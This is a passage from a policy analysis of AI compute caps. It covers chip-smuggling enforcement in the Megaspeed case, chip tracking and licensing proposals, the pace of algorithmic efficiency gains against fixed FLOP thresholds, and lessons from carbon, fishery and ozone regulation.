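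The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, under which whistleblowers could receive 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their tips, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. Civil penalties can reach twice the value of a transaction, so a tip about a $510 million diversion could in theory earn between $102 million and $306 million. This would give employees who help install hidden chips a strong reason to report them, which is useful where satellites can't help. The House has yet to approve the bill, and a whistleblower would get nothing if BIS could not collect a fine from a company abroad.

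### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. It bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to the Chinese company Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. American investigators suspected that some of the chips had gone to China itself. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged it.

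BIS opened its inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed, and a month later Nvidia put the company on an internal "no-sell" list. The system worked fairly well up to this point, since BIS had spotted a suspicious buyer and Nvidia had stopped supplying it.

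The inquiry then slowed. In August 2025, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed BIS investigators to ask for a meeting and said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had allowed him to contact them. The investigators declined. Some feared the contact could compromise the inquiry because Nvidia itself might become a subject, according to IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm Linked to Jensen Huang's Alleged Spy*, which relays New York Times reporting. Kessler told the investigators to follow the regulations.

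Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US' probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case* reports that investigators were told to get Kessler's approval for any request involving Nvidia and not to mention Megaspeed in outside communications. In late 2025 the Justice Department, which was pursuing a criminal case, asked BIS to pause its work.

The reasons for the delay are disputed. Officials told The New York Times that the handover was unusual and may have slowed efforts to stop chips reaching Megaspeed, but the newspaper did not establish that Nvidia had improperly influenced the handover. The Commerce Department says it followed its regulations, and Nvidia says it contacted officials to provide information and seek guidance. A person familiar with the inquiry denied that Nvidia had intervened, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting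 Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

Agencies often pause their own work to protect a criminal case, so the pause proves little. It is harder to explain why BIS took so long to add Megaspeed to the Entity List, a register of foreign companies that need a licence to buy American goods. Listing a company requires evidence of risk, not a conviction. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department, the State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted to list Megaspeed for months, but that the Commerce Department, which oversees BIS, controlled the listing.

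BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies on 23 November 2026 and will normally refuse licences for sales to them. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips, according to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. One of the other six is a Singapore unit of Alibaba, which denies diverting chips.

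Chris McGuire, one of the former officials in the ChinaTalk discussion, argues that the listing will barely affect Megaspeed's supply, because BIS left out a designation that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. The reply seems right for the chips that matter most to a compute cap.

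The government's restriction came 17 months after Nvidia's own. At $45,000 a chip, $4.6 billion buys about 100,000 chips. Even if they were no faster than the H100, they could complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in under five months. Nobody has accused Megaspeed or its customers of such a run. If a company did break a training cap during a similar delay, the agency could fine it afterwards, but the finished model would still exist and anyone could copy it.

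The case also shows how hard it is to count chips. Nvidia told the government that its inspections had found Megaspeed's hardware where it should be. Business Today reports that Bloomberg analyzed trade records and found that Nvidia's count had missed 50,000 chips Megaspeed bought through other hardware companies. Nvidia later said it had inspected more warehouses containing the missing hardware, but it wouldn't say how many chips it found. The AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed most countries about 50,000 chips over three years.

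The buildings Megaspeed used were not hard to find. When one landlord in Malaysia ended Megaspeed's contract in April 2026, it freed 68.4 megawatts of capacity, nearly seven times the minimum that satellites can reliably detect. Investigators instead needed an accurate inventory and an agency prepared to act on its suspicions.

### Checks on the chips themselves

Several mechanisms could give inspectors better information or make a diverted chip less useful.

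| Mechanism | What it checks or limits | Does it exist today? | Main objection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Only in part, through sellers' records and some reports to BIS | It depends on honest declarations and collects confidential business data |
| Location verification | Whether a chip is where its owner says | Yes, as Nvidia software, but on few chips | Industry calls mandatory tracking untested, and customers fear back doors |
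| Time-limited operating licence | Whether a chip still has permission to run | Apparently only as a design for AI chips | A fault or a hacker could shut down a lawful data centre |
| Interconnect limit | How fast chips can exchange data, and so how well they can share a large job | No, though US export rules once used a weak version | It slows lawful work, and engineers can adapt to it |

A registry is most useful when inspectors check it at random. Suppose a company has registered 10,000 chips and secretly sold 200 of them. An inspector who picks 100 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips has about an 87% chance of finding at least one missing. Inspectors can't draw such a sample without a registry. The replica servers alleged in the March prosecution suggest that inspectors should also switch on the chips they select, since a label is weak evidence of what is inside a box.

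Location verification can work by timing a chip's reply to a message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within two milliseconds must be within 200 kilometres of it. A reply from Guangzhou, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. The chip must sign its reply with a secret key, since otherwise another machine could answer in its place. Networks also add delays, so a slow reply does not show whether the chip is near or far.

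Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can estimate a chip's location. In November 2026 Nvidia made the software a condition for new cloud partners in Southeast Asia, then extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips, about half a percent of the 20.2 million that Epoch counted. Nvidia has not announced penalties for companies that refuse.

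TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software can cryptographically confirm the identity of chips from Nvidia's two newest generations, but not of the H100 or H200. Nvidia also hasn't said how it will verify locations during government audits. Regulators can't tell from a chip's location who is renting it, so they still need customer checks such as those in the November rule. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* argues that once chips have been sold to China, nobody can feasibly control who uses them or for what.

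Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia deliberately left out any way to switch chips off remotely. The company argued in August 2025 that such a switch would be a gift to hackers and hostile states. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to argue this, since Chinese regulators had just summoned it over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, which it denied. But the security argument is sound, because a secret that could disable every AI chip in a country would be one of the most valuable things a foreign intelligence service could steal.

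That objection is strongest against time-limited licences. Under this design, a chip would run only until its licence expired and would then need a new one, signed by the regulator or the manufacturer. Researchers call the idea offline licensing because the chip could receive the licence as a file, without an internet connection. A smuggled chip would stop working once its owner could no longer renew the licence.

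The licence period would have to be short. A stolen cluster of 10,000 H100s, at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, passes 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, so a 90-day licence would allow about three training runs of that size before the chips stopped working. A licence could instead expire after a set number of operations, which would bring the control much closer to a cap on FLOP. But frequent renewals would make lawful data centres more dependent on whoever issues the licences, and most chips now in use weren't designed to require a licence.

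The United States has tried a limit on interconnects, the links between chips. From October 2022, its export rules applied only to chips that combined high computing power with fast links. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with links less than half as fast, and sold it legally in China until BIS dropped the interconnect test a year later. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s by organizing the work so that the chips exchanged less data. A much lower limit might have stopped that training run, but it would also hinder companies that serve large models to the public, because one copy of such a model can be spread across many chips.

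### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some of these checks on exported chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of verifying that advanced AI chips sent abroad haven't gone to countries such as China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. The act isn't law yet, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips overseas.

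The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says that Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review interview, reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request for confirmation. Nvidia's decision to require its own location software two weeks later makes Foster's account more plausible, though software that works on 100,000 cooperative customers' chips may not work against a smuggler.

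The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department choose a much weaker check than electronic tracking. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which accepts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one option. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because owners who know the date can prepare for it. She is right, and nothing in the passage she quotes would stop the department from making inspections random.

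The March text also gives Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement, so if the final version keeps that deadline and becomes law this month, the checks might not start until December 2027. The requirement applies to chips exported or transferred abroad, so a foreign data centre could apparently keep its existing chips without adding anything to them. The Act would prove that tracking works on a large scale, but as a tool for a general compute cap it would miss the chips that stay in the United States, which has more chips than any other country.

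### What stricter enforcement would change

In December 2026, Rhodium Group published two scenarios that estimate how much enforcement matters. Both compare all the AI compute installed in the United States with all the compute Chinese companies can use, including chips they rent abroad. In the first, Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American compute through the large American cloud companies. In the second, the United States enforces its limits on rented compute, stops smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 sales to China.

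| Scenario | American lead in 2027 | Lead in 2030 if China's chip production grows slowly | Lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A deal on rented compute | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium says strict enforcement would double the 2027 gap between American and Chinese compute from six times to 12. If American compute is the same either way, Chinese companies would have half as much to use. The strict enforcement scenario changes three policies at once, so the headline figures don't separate the effect of catching smugglers from the effect of ending lawful sales. The figures also depend on the government being able to carry out the enforcement, which the Megaspeed case gives some reason to doubt. Rhodium itself thinks a muddled outcome between its two scenarios is most likely.

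The Institute for Progress reported an American lead of about 16 times. According to ServerNews, that figure refers to compute for training AI models, so it isn't directly comparable with these ratios.

The result in 2030 depends heavily on how fast China's own chip production grows. Moving from the deal to strict enforcement would cut the compute available to Chinese companies by about 70% if production grows slowly and by 40% if it grows fast, again assuming the same American total. The Institute for Progress expects American-designed chips to supply about 65% of China's AI compute in 2027, so American controls would still affect much of the supply. They would have much less effect on a data centre full of Huawei chips, where checking compliance would require Beijing to admit inspectors.

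## Does a fixed compute limit keep its force as methods improve?

Even if a ban on training runs above 10^25 FLOP were perfectly enforced, developers could eventually train the models it was meant to prevent without breaking the law, because they keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests, including one of PhD-level science questions. If so, a cap set between the amounts of compute used for the two models would have allowed GPT-5 while blocking GPT-4.5.

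Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Researchers usually measure its growth by how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same capability. If they need a third as much as the year before, efficiency has grown by 3x. The name is slightly misleading because the term covers gains from better training data as well as better algorithms.

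### How fast the compute requirement falls

The standard figure of about 3x a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which covers the main training runs of models from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists other sources with similar figures, including Dario Amodei's guess of about 4x.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got about 6x. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale and fitted a simple equation:

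- C = k × ln(F) + b

Among the most capable models, better methods raised capability scores by 0.297 a year at fixed training compute. Multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) raised scores by 0.168 on average. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year. But the estimate of how much scores rise with compute depends on only 12 models from three generations of Meta's LLaMA. Using one generation at a time gives anything from 4x to 20x a year, and statistical error widens the range to between 1x and 50x.

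*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the highest estimate. It identifies the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each capability level with the least compute, then fits a trend line for each level. The median line shows the compute needed falling 16x a year, and a weighted average gives about 60x. The author's overall judgement is 20x.

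| Source | Estimate per year | Range | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3x | 1.5x to 64x | Main training runs, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6x | 1x to 50x | The most capable models of their time |
| MIRI | 16x to 60x | 2x to 200x around the overall judgement of 20x | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 |

These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. It is probably faster than progress at the frontier, because a follower knows the goal is achievable and can train on the outputs of the model it is copying, which is called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for about 3% of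 the training compute. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models, while the MIRI analysis deliberately kept them. The MIRI figure also includes gains from post-training, which the 2024 paper left out.

The relevant rate depends on the level of the cap. If the cap is far below the compute used to train the largest existing models, as 10^25 is today, legislators need to know how soon someone could lawfully reproduce those models, so they need the catch-up rate. If the cap is at the frontier, the slower rate is a better guide, since nobody has a stronger model to copy.

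None of these numbers is solid. The MIRI method gives about 2x a year at one capability level and 30,000x at another, and a critic in the discussion below *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* called it unreliable for this reason. The author then predicted that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall 20-fold in a year, and the critic predicted about 13-fold. Their forecasts were closer than their views of the method, though the critic thought such forecasts would overstate true catch-up progress.

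The growth rate may also be lower than estimated. Developers train for well-known tests, which makes recent models look better than they are. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 and 2025 papers and wrote the Epoch AI essay, reports an argument that the true rate might be a ninth of the one in his 2024 paper. His own best guess, counting all training, is 10x a year, with a range from 2x to 50x.

### A cap of 10^25 FLOP after three years

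If methods improve by 3x a year, a permitted run of 10^25 FLOP will, after three years, produce a model that would take 27 times as much compute, or 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, with today's methods. At 6x a year, it would take 216 times as much. To hold capability constant, a regulator would have to divide the cap by 3 every year in the first case and by 6 in the second.

| Progress per year | Value of a 10^25 run after three years | Time until it matches a run of 5 × 10^26 today | Yearly cut that holds capability constant | Cap after three such cuts |
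| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3x | 27 times as much | 3.6 years | 67% | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 6x | 216 times as much | 2.2 years | 83% | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 10x | 1,000 times as much | 1.7 years | 90% | 10^22 |
| 20x | 8,000 times as much | 1.3 years | 95% | 1.3 × 10^21 |

Even on the lowest of these estimates, a developer could lawfully match today's largest publicly estimated run in under four years. If regulators lowered the cap at the wrong rate, the error would compound. For example, if they cut it by 67% a year while methods improved 6x a year, the effective compute of a permitted run would double every year.

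The cuts also make the cap harder to enforce. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. A cap that started at 10^25 and kept pace with 6x progress a year would fall to that level in a little over two years. In less than four years, it would fall to what a single H100 can do in a year. Inspectors can watch large data centres, but they would struggle to find every cluster of 16 chips. Barnett (2026) says in *The Closing Window* that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

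### Whether methods would improve as fast under a cap

These calculations assume that progress continues at its old rate after the cap takes effect. Researchers measured that rate in years when the compute used for the largest models grew about fivefold a year, and a cap would end that growth.

Ho and colleagues estimate that with training compute held fixed, better methods alone would add about 0.3 points a year to their capability scale. Frontier models have gained about 0.55 points a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On these figures, freezing training compute would cut the pace of progress by a little under half. But Ho and colleagues assume that better methods save the same proportion of compute in small runs as in large ones, and they didn't have enough data to test that.

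Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence that efficiency gains depend on the size of the training run. Earlier work had estimated a total gain of 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. When they removed individual innovations from small models and retrained them, they could explain less than a tenfold gain, and they estimate that innovations they didn't test add less than another tenfold. The rest seems to come mainly from methods that help more as runs get larger. The most important was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the LSTM. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as they required better performance.

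A 22,000-fold gain over 11 years is about 2.5x a year, and a 100-fold gain is about 1.5x. If progress under a cap slowed to 1.5x a year, a run of 10^25 FLOP after three years would match a run about three and a half times as large using the starting methods, and a fixed cap would remain fairly effective.

Relying on that would be optimistic, though. Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments below about 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated to 10^23. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would still allow runs large enough for methods that depend on scale to work well. Epoch AI also points out that models recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. A cap would probably slow progress, but nobody has good evidence on how much.

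### What 36 past innovations needed

A cap could also slow progress by depriving researchers of the compute they need for experiments. Barnett tested this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (July 2025). He listed 36 innovations used to train Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3, such as the transformer and more efficient ways to divide work among chips. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate the total FLOP of its experiments and the speed of the hardware they ran on.

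Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under two kinds of cap. A FLOP cap limits the operations a researcher may use in a period, for instance 10^21 a month. A hardware cap limits the combined speed of the chips a researcher may own and use. A FLOP cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a hardware cap of eight H100s. Nine of the 36 needed almost no FLOP, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without a full training run. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

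The result looks different when his list is divided by date. The table counts the innovations whose experiments used less than a given total.

| Date of innovation | Number | Under 10^21 FLOP | Under 10^22 FLOP | Under 10^23 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014–2022 | 22 | 15 | 19 | 21 |
| 2023 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| All | 36 | 18 | 24 | 29 |

A limit of 10^21 FLOP would have allowed exactly half of the innovations, but none from 2024. Barnett found that the compute used grew about 2.5x a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. He projects that the median among the remaining innovations will reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, so caps near that level may start to slow research.

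The evidence on hardware caps is weaker. Barnett has no hardware figure for 13 of the 36 innovations, including all eight from 2024. Seven of those eight used more than 6 × 10^22 FLOP. On eight H100s, at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, their experiments would have taken between eight months and nearly four years. A cap of eight H100s would probably have delayed recent work considerably, unless researchers had found smaller experiments that answered the same questions.

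They might have, since the teams in his sample had plenty of compute and little reason to save it. But the totals leave out failed experiments and later checks at larger scale. The study also counts every innovation equally, although Gundlach and colleagues credit the transformer, which needed only 4 × 10^19 FLOP, with most of the gains they could explain. It covers neither post-training nor the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI.

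Barnett's conclusion is much better supported for the caps that legislators are likely to consider. No innovation on his list used more than 4 × 10^23 FLOP in total, so a ban on single runs above 10^25, or even 10^24, would have stopped none of the published experiments. Such a ban also doesn't limit the number of smaller runs. The compute figures support his conclusion here, though it also suits his wider argument, since he co-wrote Scher and colleagues' treaty, which bans research as well as large runs.

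### Training across several sites

Newer methods make it easier to split a training run between sites, because each site can train longer before exchanging updates. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett notes that frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing research on this, and that one group trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet.

Developers can stay under a cap on cluster size by spreading a training run across many small sites, but a cap on the run's total FLOP still applies if the law adds the sites together. Fifty clusters of 16 H100s, each too small to need registration under Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty, could together perform 10^25 FLOP in a year if the slow connections between them didn't reduce efficiency. In practice they would lose some efficiency, and the limited memory at each site would restrict the size of the model.

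Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to looking for secret data centres. They also suggest limiting the connections out of a site. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but an external link just large enough to send text to users and too small for training updates. This would work only at sites that inspectors know about.

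### Post-training and the compute spent on answers

Compute used in post-training is harder to count because much of it can look like ordinary use of the model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and further training makes successful behaviour more likely. Much of the compute goes into generating the attempts, which looks very similar to answering users. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models, which are trained this way to work through problems step by step, improved on some science and mathematics tests by as much as they would have with roughly ten times more training compute.

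A FLOP cap covers this work only if it counts every stage, including the original model's training. Otherwise a developer could download a model that someone else trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, add 9 × 10^24 of its own and report a run below 10^25. The law would also need a rule for distillation, because the compute used to train the teacher model doesn't appear in the student's total. A hardware cap avoids having to define what counts, since post-training takes time on the same chips.

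Developers can also improve results after training by letting a model work longer on each question. A cap on training compute doesn't cover this. A cap on the chips a company may hold or rent does limit it, because the company has less compute for every use. But a model that took 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a few, and some harmful tasks cost little. The full text of the MIRI analysis cites a paper in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. A hardware cap would limit how many copies of a model someone could run, but a few copies could still do damage.

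| Activity | Cap on the FLOP of a run | Cap on the size of one cluster | Cap on all the chips a company holds or rents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training across several sites | Covered if the law adds the sites together | Not covered | Covered |
| Reinforcement learning and other post-training | Covered if the law counts every stage | Slowed at each site | Covered |
| More compute for each answer | Not covered | Limited at each site | Covered in total, but cheap harmful uses remain possible |

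### Ways to adjust the limit

The simplest response is for the law to lower the limit each year on a fixed schedule. Developers could plan for the reductions, and officials wouldn't have to argue for a new one every year. But the legislature would have to choose the rate in advance, and credible estimates of how much methods improve each year range from below 2x to above 20x. A fixed schedule also couldn't respond to a sudden improvement.

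A limit on hardware covers more activities than a limit on training runs, and a tight one would also slow the experiments that produce better methods, but it still loses force as methods improve. The 758 H100s that the November rule lets a Chinese company rent can perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year. If methods become six times as efficient over a year, next year's models from those chips would match ones that need 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP today. A hardware limit therefore needs to be lowered over time too, and if it counts chips rather than their speed, it also needs to be lowered whenever chips get faster.

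Capability tests can catch a dangerous model that used less compute than the cap allows. But they come after training, and Barnett argues that nobody can then reliably prove to another country that a developer has deleted every copy. Even for the largest open models, a copy takes up only about a terabyte. Tests work better as evidence for changing the cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel should revise the limit whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. If a developer used 2 × 10^24 FLOP to match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the panel would cut the cap by a factor of five.

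The panel would need to be careful with single results. In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a week after xAI released Grok 3. The MIRI analysis puts the two at a similar capability level but estimates that Claude took far less compute. The gap arose because xAI had used more compute than it needed, not because methods had improved that much in a week. A panel that followed the rule mechanically would have cut the limit drastically for no good reason.

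Some researchers would also restrict the research itself. Barnett thinks governments would need to do so to hold AI development back for more than a few months, and suggests regularly interviewing the fairly small number of people who can advance the frontier. That would become much less effective once AI systems could do the research.

Another option is to set the threshold relative to the leading model, for example at a tenth of its training compute. This works well for oversight. If the largest training run uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP, developers must report any run above 5 × 10^25. If the largest run grows fivefold in a year, the threshold rises to 2.5 × 10^26, and the regulator can keep focusing on the few companies near the frontier without asking the legislature for a new number.

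As a cap, the same formula fails, whatever multiple the law uses:

- If developers may use twice the leader's compute, each new leader doubles the limit for the next. Five generations later the limit is 32 times higher.
- If they may use exactly as much as the leader, compute stops growing but capability doesn't. With 3x progress, a run of the same size is worth 27 times as much after three years.
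- If they may use only a tenth, the limit stays where it is until someone builds a better model with a tenth of the compute. It then falls tenfold, but only after the frontier has moved.

To keep frontier capabilities from advancing, a law would have to tie the cap to a fixed capability instead of a fixed amount of compute. It could name a model that existed when the law took effect and set the limit below the least compute anyone has since used to match that model. That limit would fall as methods improved. But the regulator would need accurate training records from every developer, and a company that discovered a method requiring much less compute would have a strong reason to hide it, because reporting it would lower the company's own limit.

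## Which design features stop a cap from being weakened

A compute cap must tighten over time to stay effective, and the companies it restricts will have more money to oppose it each year. Governments faced similar pressure when they limited carbon emissions, fishing and ozone-depleting chemicals. Their results varied widely, and much of the difference came from details such as who set the limit and how officials counted exemptions.

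### Too many carbon permits

Since 2005, power stations and factories in the EU have had to hand in one permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The number of permits is supposed to cap total emissions. At first each government proposed the number for its own industry, often using companies' estimates of their emissions, and had little reason to be stricter than its neighbours. Ellerman and Buchner (2008), in *Over-Allocation or Abatement?*, found that emissions were about 4% below the number of permits issued. When the figures became public in spring 2006, the price of a permit fell from about €30 to less than half that within weeks, and it was close to zero by the end of 2007.

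The next phase went wrong because a recession cut emissions and companies could use credits from projects abroad in place of permits. They handed in more than 1 billion of these credits between 2008 and 2012. By 2013 the market had a surplus of about 2.1 billion permits, more than a year's emissions, and a permit cost less than €5.

The EU then replaced the national caps with a single one. In 2019 it started a reserve that withholds permits from auction, by formula, whenever the surplus exceeds 833 million. In 2023 the EU cancelled about 2.5 billion of the withheld permits, and by then the price had passed €80. Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union Emissions Trading System reduced CO2 emissions despite low prices*, estimate that even the weak cap prevented 1.2 billion tonnes of emissions from 2008 to 2016, or 3.8%.

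Tradable permits could work for a limit on a country's total stock of chips, but they would defeat a limit on the size of each training run. Companies can trade carbon permits without defeating the cap because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it. But if ten companies could each train with 10^25 FLOP and one bought the others' rights, it could carry out a run of 10^26 FLOP without raising the national total. The EU could also correct a loose carbon cap years later by withdrawing permits, whereas a government can't withdraw a dangerous model that someone trained and copied while a compute cap was too loose.

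### Catch limits and scientific advice

EU ministers set annual catch limits for shared fish stocks after scientists advise them on how much fleets can safely take. *Landing the blame* (Carpenter, Kleinjans and colleagues, 2016) compared the limits with the advice from 2001 to 2015. Ministers exceeded the advice in about seven cases out of ten, by an average of 20%. Each minister could gain a larger quota for the national fleet, while all the countries shared the harm from a smaller stock. A 2013 law required ministers to reach sustainable levels by 2020, but they still set some limits for that year above the advice.

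In the United States, regional fishery councils may not set catch limits above what their scientists recommend, so they argue mainly about how to divide the total. If a fleet catches too much, managers have to correct for it, often by deducting the excess from a later year's limit. About 50 American fish stocks have recovered since 2000.

The American rule is still vulnerable to political pressure. In 2017 the Commerce Department extended private anglers' red snapper season in the Gulf of Mexico from three days to 42 while acknowledging that the anglers would exceed their catch limit, and environmental groups sued.

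A scientific panel on AI would have much weaker evidence than fisheries scientists, who can survey a fish stock and learn within a few years whether their advice was wrong. No survey can show how much compute is dangerous, so companies would find the panel's figure easier to dispute. The American rule would still stop officials from raising a limit above that figure, but it wouldn't ensure that the figure was correct.

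### Ozone-depleting chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs, chemicals found in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the century. Its members soon decided to end nearly all of that use by 1996. A two-thirds vote is enough to speed up cuts to a chemical the treaty already covers, and the decision binds every member, so one government can't block it. Countries have now phased out about 99% of the chemicals the treaty covers.

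The pesticide methyl bromide shows how much the form of an exemption matters. Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries banned its ordinary use from 2005 but could ask for exemptions for "critical uses" if they justified each request and stated the amount in tonnes. In 2005 the American exemption was about 37% of the country's earlier use, and in 2016 it was under 1%. The protocol also exempts methyl bromide used to kill pests in traded goods. That exemption has no ceiling or end date, and the use it covers has stayed near 10,000 tonnes a year. Farmers had better alternatives than ports did, which explains part of the difference, but governments also had no deadline to find alternatives for ports.

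The protocol bars members from trading the listed chemicals with non-members, which gave chemical users everywhere a reason to want their government to join. Every UN member eventually joined. The November rule threatens to restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, but this pressure is weaker because a single government makes the threat and could drop it in a trade deal.

The Montreal Protocol had two advantages that a compute cap would lack. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, whereas the nearest substitute for compute is better training methods, which weaken the cap. Scientists can also measure CFCs in the air, but no instrument can measure the world's training compute from outside the data centres. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) reported a rise that official production figures couldn't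 explain. Other researchers traced about half of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

### Who sets the number, and how it changes

The American fisheries rule suggests that a body with no duty to promote AI should set the cap, while other officials make decisions within it. Moving the decision out of the Commerce Department would only partly protect the cap. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that President Trump suggested the commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Any agency that takes orders from the president could face the same pressure, whether or not it promotes exports.

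One reason to put the cap in a statute is that officials can suspend a regulation without Congress. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule as a regulation, and according to Mondaq, an under secretary's instruction to enforcement staff was enough to suspend it. Only Congress can change a statute, though it may do so readily. It has raised, extended or redefined the federal debt limit nearly 80 times since 1960. A statute would be better still if it let the agency lower the cap but not raise it.

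A cap's starting level matters as much as the power to change it. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, calculated that all the major American cloud companies would comfortably meet the Diffusion Rule's limits on computing power abroad for several years. The EU's first carbon caps were also set above what companies already emitted. Legislators can reduce this risk by basing the cap on audited figures from before the debate began, since companies that expect a limit based on their current use have a reason to inflate it.

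A schedule of automatic cuts tightens a cap even if officials do nothing. Without one, opponents only have to keep officials from acting while methods improve. The January 2026 limit on chip sales to China instead loosens automatically, because the Federal Register text ties it to American sales, so it rises without anyone deciding to raise it. Setting a cap in TPP rather than in number of chips also keeps it from loosening as chips get faster. Patel and colleagues point out that the Diffusion Rule's small-order allowance of 1,700 H100s came to fewer than 500 of Nvidia's later GB300s.

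Under Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty, any change to the limits needs the agreement of both the United States and China. They say this lets the treaty resist pressure to relax the limits, but it also lets either country veto a cut, a weakness they seem to underrate. The head of the treaty's technical body can lower a limit immediately in an emergency, but the lower limit lapses after 30 days unless both countries approve it. If the ban on research fails and methods keep improving, a deadlock would leave the limit unchanged while it became less effective. An emergency cut would be much safer if it stayed in force until both countries voted to end it.

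### Allocation and exemptions

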